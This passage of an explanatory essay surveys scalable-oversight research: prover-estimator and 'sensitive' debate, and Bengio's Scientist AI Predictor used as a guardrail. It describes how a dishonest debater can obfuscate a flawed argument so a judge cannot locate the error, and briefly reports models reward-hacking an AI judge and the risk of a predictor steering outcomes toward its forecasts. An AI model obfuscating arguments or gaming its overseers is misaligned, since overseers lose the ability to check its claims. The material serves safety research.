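| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |

As in the raffle, where every ticket will probably lose but one must win, each of the 1,024 subclaims is probably true but at least one is false. Someone who checks a few will almost certainly find them all true. A judge who checks steps in a long honest argument will also find them all true, so the two arguments look nearly the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, in which the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this requirement was probably too demanding.

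Marginal probabilities also can't express what the honest debater knows about how subclaims depend on each other. A debater who gives 50% to each of two subclaims hasn't told the judge that they can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters give conditional probabilities, such as 50% for the first subclaim and 0% for the second if the first is true. The judge can then see the dependence the debater is claiming, but still can't tell whether the debater is right about it.

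*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a different remedy, in which the second debater challenges the first to solve similar problems with planted solutions. For example, the second debater could multiply two large primes and ask the first to find them from the product. If the first debater failed, that would suggest it can't know that a range contains no factors. According to the post, this works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

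### One side gives probabilities, the other attacks them

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025, revised July 2026) describes a form of debate in which the second debater no longer has to find the mistake. At the start, the first debater, called the prover, says whether the main claim is true, and the second, called the estimator, gives the claim a probability. Each round of the revised version then goes as follows.

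1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for how their truth determines the truth of the claim.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, like the eight-row table for the football Saturday.
4. This table implies a probability for the current claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
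5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next, and its marginal probability in the table becomes the estimator's probability for it.

In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the table. Later rounds count for more, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the claim is that a river flooded a village in 1823. The prover names a parish register, a newspaper and a diary, and everyone accepts that the claim is true if at least two of them report the flood, and false otherwise. All three report it. The weights are 4/9 for the opening, 2/3 for the split and 1 for the person's check. The prover earns 4/9 times the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer in the opening.

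| What the estimator does | Opening | Split | Person's check | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 to the claim and to each document | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives 0.3 to the claim, then 0.9 to each document independently | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Gives 0.3 to the claim, then a table that agrees with 0.3 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the documents imply a probability of 0.97 for the flood, so the prover profits from the gap between 0.97 and 0.3. In the third row, the estimator avoids this by giving a probability of 0.7 that two of the three documents omit the flood, spread evenly over the three pairs. But then each document has a probability of only 0.53 of reporting the flood, and the person opens one and finds the flood in it. Either way, the estimator loses more than it would have by giving honest probabilities.

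Now suppose the prover defends a false claim with a hundred subclaims. The argument requires all of them to be true, but exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. An estimator that knows the main claim is false gives it a probability of 0. In the estimator's table, exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 0.99, and the table is consistent with the 0 for the main claim. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, so its expected gain is zero.

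So the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the flaw, but only because it can express dependence between the subclaims. If it had treated the hundred subclaims as independent, its table would have implied a probability of 0.37 for the main claim, and the prover could have profited from the difference.

### What the theorems promise

The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. The guarantee assumes that the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and that its argument is "stable", meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion much. In the flood example, the minimum average reward is 0.44.

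*Soundness* means that for any prover strategy, some estimator with only moderately more computation than the prover can limit the prover's average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that lies about a tenth of the questions therefore earns about a tenth less than an honest one with stable arguments. This limit holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable, so an obfuscated argument brings no advantage.

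The estimator's probabilities can be wrong, as long as the prover can't tell them from the truth on average over many questions. If certain subclaims tend to fail together, the estimator's tables have to reflect this only when the prover could notice it.

The proof also shows only that a fairly small estimator exists, not how to build it. The procedure in the proof starts with uniform probabilities and repeatedly corrects them against the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure can't be run, so training would have to find the estimator.

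The estimator also has to write out a full table in every round. For *q* subclaims, the bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem is useful only when each split has a few subclaims, so the hundred in the example would take several rounds. A debate follows a single branch and produces one small table per round, so nobody states a joint distribution over the whole argument.

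### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

| Argument | ρ | Largest effect of an error of one percentage point in every subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three documents must report the flood, and all do | 1.5 | 1.5 points |
| Most studies must support a drug, and two thirds do | 4 | 4 points |
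| Most of 99 papers must support a claim, and 50 do | 50 | 50 points |
| All of a hundred steps must be correct, and they are | 100 | 100 points |

In the drug example, a quarter of the studies that support the drug, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If there is a 4% chance that a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong together, each supporting study has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

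The last row shows why completeness needs stability. Suppose an honest prover presents a hundred correct steps and the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3. The estimator can support this with a table in which there is a 0.7 probability that exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong. This is almost the same table that rightly defeated the obfuscated argument. Each step then gets 0.993, so the person's check earns the prover only 0.007. With the weights from the flood example, the prover's total is 0.14 instead of 0.44.

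Larger weights on later rounds would protect this prover but would make the guaranteed reward very small compared with the largest possible one. The guarantee is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with *d* rounds of splitting. With ρ at 100 and a single split, that is 1/10,000. With ρ at 4 and five splits, it is about 1/4,000, so even fairly stable arguments give a weak training signal.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. That definition limited the errors in the *conditional* probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, while the revised definition limits errors in the *marginal* probabilities. Suppose that 66 of 99 studies support the drug. If each of the 66 has at most a 1% chance of failing whatever happened to the others, the chance that 17 fail and overturn the majority is less than 10⁻¹⁸. But an estimator could assign a 3.9%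 probability to 17 of them, chosen at random, failing *together*. Each study's marginal error would still be 1%, and the prover can bet only on that error when it picks a study. The revised definition therefore has to allow for every joint distribution with the given marginals.

### Evidence with a common flaw

It isn't obvious how often honest arguments are stable. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the paper's first version, suggests treating subclaims as pieces of evidence, so that the conclusion holds if enough of them do. The full paper makes this precise by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. If 21 sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 740,000 cases.

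Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that the protocol doesn't check this independence, and that asking the human judge more questions can't verify it. They also say that safety depends on this independence when someone uses the voting method to make an argument stable.

A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines what happens when the sources aren't independent. Suppose they all rely on the same assumption, which fails 10% of the time. Each source is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual, but now the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however many sources there are. Much weaker dependence matters too. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.01, a hundred sources are equivalent to about fifty independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than a hundred independent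 ones.

The post was written by someone who doesn't work on debate and who asked others to check the reasoning. Its main point is correct, but a flaw that affects every source isn't quite the worst case, although the post suggests it is. A flaw that affects a random eleven of the 21 sources can occur 19% of the time while each source is still wrong only 10% of the time.

The revised definition of stability already covers this worst case. When 21 sources all agree, ρ is about 1.9, so errors of 10% in each can change the result by at most 19 points, whatever the correlations. This guarantee is much weaker than it would be if the sources were independent, because adding more sources can't bring the error down towards zero.

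However, dependence can still make the agreed rule that connects the subclaims to the conclusion unsound. In the drug example, the debate establishes that most studies support the drug. If the studies share a flaw, most of them could support the drug even though it doesn't work. Someone has to decide whether the studies' support justifies concluding that the drug works, which means judging how their errors are related. The post suggests estimating correlations from a prover's past debates, but notes that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

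### Doing without the probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that drops the estimator's probabilities. The first debater states which subclaims are true. If the second debater shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using weights that depend only on the structure of the argument.

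Suppose the first debater falsely claims that a majority of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 as supporting it. At most 49 can actually support it, so at least 17 of the 66 listings are lies, and a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the chance of picking a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round, the chance of still following a lie after *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that is about one in a thousand, whereas a full search of the argument would cover 99⁵ final subclaims, or about 9.5 billion. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

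Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the person only to answer questions. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgments proportional to ρ^d to detect a false conclusion reliably. For an argument in which all of 1,024 steps must be correct, that is on the order of a thousand judgments. Splitting the argument into pairs doesn't reduce this number, because each pair has a ρ of 2 and there are ten rounds, so ρ^d is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

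A long bundle is this kind of argument, since it is true only if every claim in it is true. Debate therefore offers no general shortcut for confirming a text the length of a library. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different, so a text full of restatements might need far fewer judgments. But to take advantage of this, we would need to know which claims restate one another.

### How much does this change?

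Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why not, since many people hadn't realised that the problem affected only completeness. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. Refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated is an easy way to avoid being fooled, but it also means rejecting long honest arguments in which every step matters. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post.

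Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. The later lower bound supports it, at least for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscation is rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can support most of what they know with a short, stable argument. The people in the physics debates might have found such arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. But a model that learned to translate a language from raw text might know what a sentence means without having an argument of this kind. The other hope is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters *would* know where a flaw was if there was one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but not which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

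Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a problem about coherence. If people consistently rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, the estimator can either predict these ratings and risk inconsistent probabilities, or stay consistent and disagree with the person in the last round. A prover who chooses the subclaims can exploit either the inconsistency or the disagreement. Irving replied that such biases could make the answer wrong even if people checked every branch, and called this "a big issue". The conjunction fallacy is a bias of this kind.

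Experiments so far provide little evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger language models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training. But their main model had only a billion parameters and their largest had eight billion, so the results may not apply to more capable models. Guan and Hou also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

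Other forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, trained models on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. When a model trained alone, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) found that adding rounds of debate made it harder to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser, but only if the judge was capable enough.

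These experiments used tasks such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where researchers could check the answers and so measure whether debate helps. The harder case is a question whose answer depends on many uncertain, related claims, where researchers have no answer key to check whether the debaters have judged the connections correctly.

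## Can a model be trained to hold coherent probabilities over statements?

Debate and learning the prior both rely on people to judge at least a few claims. Yoshua Bengio proposes to do without those judgments. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on a "Scientist AI", whose central part is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement in ordinary language and any context, and gives the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero, someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05.

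In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the Predictor's target as a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would reach by updating a fixed prior on all the training data. These probabilities come from a single distribution, so they are coherent, and a Predictor that matched them exactly would be coherent too.

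### One post about a fallen tree

On the Saturday of the storm, a villager called Dana posts "A tree is down on Mill Road." Before training, a program rewrites this as "Dana wrote on the village forum at 8:10 that a tree is down on Mill Road," which is true even if Dana was mistaken or joking. The program writes only direct measurements, program outputs and proved results as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and give requirements for it, but no finished algorithm.

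Contextualisation is meant to let a model learn from false text without treating it as true. If the internet filled up with pages declaring that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that a model trained on contextualised versions of those pages would mainly learn about the people who wrote them.

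Whether a tree is really down is a latent variable, because no record states it as a fact. A second network, the Explainer, proposes a few latent statements that might be relevant to a question. Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among them. The Predictor then estimates the probabilities of these statements and averages over the possibilities.

Suppose someone who has seen Dana's post asks whether the bus is late. In the storm network, a tree comes down on 20% of Saturdays. If Dana would write the post with probability 0.5 when a tree is down and 0.02 when none is, the probability of a fallen tree given the post is

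0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86

The bus is late with probability 0.9 if the tree is down and 0.2 if it isn't, so the answer is

0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.2 ≈ 0.80

With many latent statements, the system samples combinations of truth values instead of adding up every case.

A second post saying the same thing raises the probability of a fallen tree to 0.99 if its author saw the road independently and is as reliable as Dana. If the author only copied Dana, the probability stays at 0.86. The records therefore include each claim's author, place and time, which can help the Predictor distinguish the two cases.

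### Where the dependence comes from

The prior is over causal models, each a program that computes whether a statement is true from its causes and random noise. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours models with short descriptions. Models that predict the data well then gain probability. Nobody specifies how storms, trees and buses are connected or rates claims one by one. The joint probability of a set of statements is the average of the probabilities the models assign to it, weighted by each model's posterior probability.

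In principle, this can find a hidden cause that the forecaster never thought of, such as a storm. Suppose one program treats the fallen tree, the power cut and the cancelled match as independent, and another, 40 bits longer, adds a hidden storm that causes all three. If each extra bit halves a program's prior, the longer program starts at odds of about a trillion to one against. But if both programs have the right marginal probabilities, the one with the storm predicts each Saturday's events better by 0.13 bits on average. After about 310 Saturdays, or six years, the two programs are equally probable, and after twelve years the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of the one with the storm.

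A description-length prior also avoids the problem that restatements cause for learning the prior. A program that contains a claim needs few extra bits to account for a thousand paraphrases of it, whereas a thousand unrelated claims each need their own description. People don't have to decide which claims restate one another, because the shortest program that works already reflects the overlap. The main difficulty is finding that program, or even a good approximation to the posterior.

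### Which language, and which models?

The length of a description depends on the language. In English, "there was a storm" is short because people have a word for storms, while a pattern that nobody has named might take a paragraph. For programming languages, the difference is limited. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages never adds more than that length to a description. But that length may be large. If switching adds 1,000 bits to the program with the storm and nothing to its rival, the program with the storm needs about 150 years of Saturdays to catch up instead of six.

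With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering for questions the data can settle. For a one-off future, there may never be enough data, and two reasonable languages could give very different posteriors that are both coherent.

Bengio and colleagues also require the class of causal models to include a correct one, whose probabilities match the true ones. They allow programs of any length, written in code, mathematics or ordinary language, and argue that these can express every known scientific theory. This makes the requirement much easier to meet than for a network with a fixed list of variables. But a correct model could be so long that no realistic amount of data would make it probable. They accept that several theories will remain plausible when data and computing power are limited, so they want a posterior over models instead of a single best one.

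*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the plan, objects that observations can't identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly.

Bengio and colleagues build in the first of these assumptions by ruling out models in which an effect comes before its cause. That excludes a fallen tree causing the storm, but doesn't determine whether the tree or the wind brought down the power line. This ambiguity doesn't affect joint probabilities, as with the direction of an arrow in a Bayesian network, but it matters for predicting the effects of an action, which the Scientist AI is also supposed to do.

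### Does "X is true" mean that X is true?

A latent variable named "a tree is down" might track what a well-informed villager would say about trees rather than whether a tree is down. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the intended meaning because it gives the shorter explanation. One fact about a tree can explain Dana's post, a council notice in another language, a photograph and a late bus. A variable with some other meaning would need extra description to fit all of these, and its predictions would have to be better by enough to make up for the added length.

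The argument is persuasive for trees, which leave plenty of evidence besides what people write, but weaker for subjects where nearly all the evidence is expert opinion. In those subjects, "the experts believe X" can explain the records as well as "X is true", and sometimes better, because it also explains the experts' mistakes. Coherence doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a perfectly consistent expert's beliefs obey the rules of probability even when they are false.

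When asked in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio answered that the meanings of latent variables might drift, which he couldn't completely rule out. He suggested testing whether the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. This test would catch a variable that had come to mean something bizarre, but it might miss one that had come to mean "what experts say", since ordinary language models learn from what people say.

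Bengio and colleagues also propose tests that compare a claim's probability with those of its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with that of the statement that someone made the claim. The last comparison is the most useful here. For a popular myth, a model should assign a probability near 1 to "many people have written this" and near 0 to the myth itself.

### Proved, required and assumed

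Bengio and colleagues distinguish between results they prove, requirements that a finished system would have to meet, and assumptions they support with informal arguments.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Some causal model in the class is correct | required |
| The training objective is zero for the posterior and positive for any other set of answers | required |
| Models in which facts help explain what people say come to dominate the posterior | assumed |
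| The Predictor learns the intended meanings of statements | assumed |
| The Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it will face | assumed |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | proved, if the answers converge |

The second row specifies only the minimum of the training objective. The average squared difference between the Predictor's answers and the posterior would meet the requirement, for example, but calculating it would require the posterior, which the Predictor is meant to supply. A usable objective has to have the same minimum but be calculated from the data and the prior alone. It has to include the preference for short programs as well as reward coherence and a good fit to the data, because many coherent distributions fit the same data.

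The last row concerns a property called epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, so failures become rare if errors that large become rare as training continues. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumption of convergence.

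That assumption is strong. Approximating the posterior is NP-hard in general even for an ordinary Bayesian network whose tables are all known, and here the network itself is unknown. The Predictor could still converge "with enough computation", but the amount needed may be far beyond what is feasible. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

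Their guarantees are also weak for long bundles. The joint probability of a long description is usually tiny, so a Predictor can give it 10⁻²⁰ when the posterior is 10⁻³⁰ and still easily pass the test of caution. In practice, each question is meant to be about a short statement, so the probability of a long description has to be calculated with the chain rule, and small errors in the same direction build up.

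### How to penalise an inconsistency

Suppose the Predictor, asked directly, gives a probability of 0.60 to the bus being late after Dana's post. Its answers about the tree imply 0.80, so at least one of its answers must be wrong. Training could shrink this gap, about 1.0 in log-odds, by adjusting the network's weights. Potash used such gaps to test finished models rather than to train them.

Bengio and colleagues want to train the model by removing such inconsistencies. They cite earlier work by Oliver Richardson, their second author, that treats a model's training loss as a measure of how far its probabilities conflict. But they give no formula for measuring inconsistency in the Scientist AI, and an exact measure of total inconsistency would be hard to calculate. It would be zero only for coherent probabilities, so calculating it would also solve the coherence problem, which Georgakopoulos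 and his co-authors proved NP-complete.

A penalty on the gap also doesn't determine which answer should move. Training could raise the 0.60 to 0.80, or lower the probability of a fallen tree until the other answers also imply 0.60. Records of when buses were late can settle this if there are enough similar cases.

If the Predictor were perfectly coherent, averaging over the tree, the storm or any other latent statement the Explainer proposed would give the same answer. With an imperfect Predictor, the choice affects the result. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor checks them as a neutral estimator. But if the Predictor's answers conflict, a misleading choice of latent statements could elicit the wrong ones. Averaging over several sets of statements reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

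### What sampled checks can miss

Training cannot check every combination of statements, so the objective averages over a sample of questions. A sampled check, like a debate, may cover only a few of the twelve claims about the stopped clock. The model's probabilities for those few can be coherent even when its probabilities for all twelve are not.

A short question such as "Is the hour hand between 12 and 8?" could expose the error if the sample included it. Claims scattered through a library may have no such short summary, the difficulty Hubinger raised for market making.

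Sampling can also miss an inconsistency that rarely shows up. If only one check in a trillion reveals it, a billion checks will probably not find it.

Bengio and colleagues require training to give extra weight to questions about safety, which would help reduce errors where they matter most. The Scientist AI's first planned use is as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a 55% probability but estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

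Even accurate checks on single answers don't guarantee that all the answers together are safe. Suppose a thousand answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of some harm, and the increases add up. The probability of that harm would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, and say that designers must check or assume a separate limit on the total.

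Bengio and colleagues' argument about rare failures also has the dependence problem. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 wrong safety judgments before many users came to serious harm. If 1% of possible Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ make them all. They call this a heuristic and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one Predictor in a million is systematically wrong about what harms people in conversation, and this causes all 10,000 errors, the fraction is at least 10⁻⁶. They recognise that this kind of systematic error would be dangerous and argue that it should be rare, but they haven't measured how rare it is.

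### When a forecast changes the outcome

The Predictor is part of the world it describes, so publishing a probability can change the right answer. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the published forecast is 0.2 or lower, but a higher forecast will make worried customers withdraw their money, raising the probability to 0.9. Then either 0.05 or 0.9 would be correct once published, and requiring coherence doesn't determine which one to publish.

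The Predictor would therefore estimate how likely the bank is to fail *if* the system publishes a given number. Separate code would choose which number to publish using explicit rules, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so that it has no incentive to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this incentive to that of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions remains an open problem.

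### Replies about limited computing and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by arguing that the Predictor can be useful without it. The Explainer narrows the calculation to a few relevant statements, and the user leaves a margin for error. If an action is acceptable only when the probability of harm is below 1%, and the Predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail should allow the action only when the Predictor's estimate is below 0.6%. When the uncertainty is too large, the system should abstain.

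This works if someone knows how large the error can be. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work and suggest training a separate estimator for it. One could also ask the Predictor whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. That is a mathematical question with a definite answer, even though the harm itself is uncertain. But the answer may take too long to calculate, like the distant digits of pi in logical induction, so the Predictor could be wrong about it as well. Margins and abstention are still sensible for decisions about single actions. They help much less in comparing two long descriptions, because a system that abstained whenever it was unsure would rarely answer.

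The other standard objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A model may represent a fact internally without reporting it, and if nobody can observe the fact, training can't reward the model for reporting it truthfully. Bengio and colleagues say their design solves part of this problem. The Explainer has to put its latent statements into words, the Predictor has to assign them probabilities, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore create an inconsistency, which training would penalise.

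They accept that the network could still hold knowledge it never expresses in words. In his talk, Bengio claims only that the system may withhold things it knows, but that with enough data and computing power we can trust it when it is confident. That may be enough for a guardrail, which can treat "I don't know" as a reason to block an action. But his claim still depends on statements keeping their intended meanings. An explanation could be consistent throughout and still describe only what an expert would believe.

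### No trained Predictor yet

Bengio and colleagues' paper contains no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research*, a list of the organisation's work, included no results from a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues do cite an early implementation from 2022, in which Deleu and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate a posterior over the graphs of Bayesian networks. That is a much smaller task, because the variables are fixed in advance and it doesn't involve interpreting sentences.

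In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a system to compete with the largest models from scratch would cost billions. The introduction to the interview notes that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing core components. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

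Smaller experiments could provide useful evidence sooner. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could test the approach, although the safety argument applies to a Predictor trained from scratch. Such a test should include inconsistencies that training didn't target, because the forecaster that Paleka and colleagues adjusted for consistency improved only on the checks they had designed it to pass. A consistency penalty would be more promising if it also reduced inconsistencies between statements that training had never compared, and if the answers moved closer to the truth.
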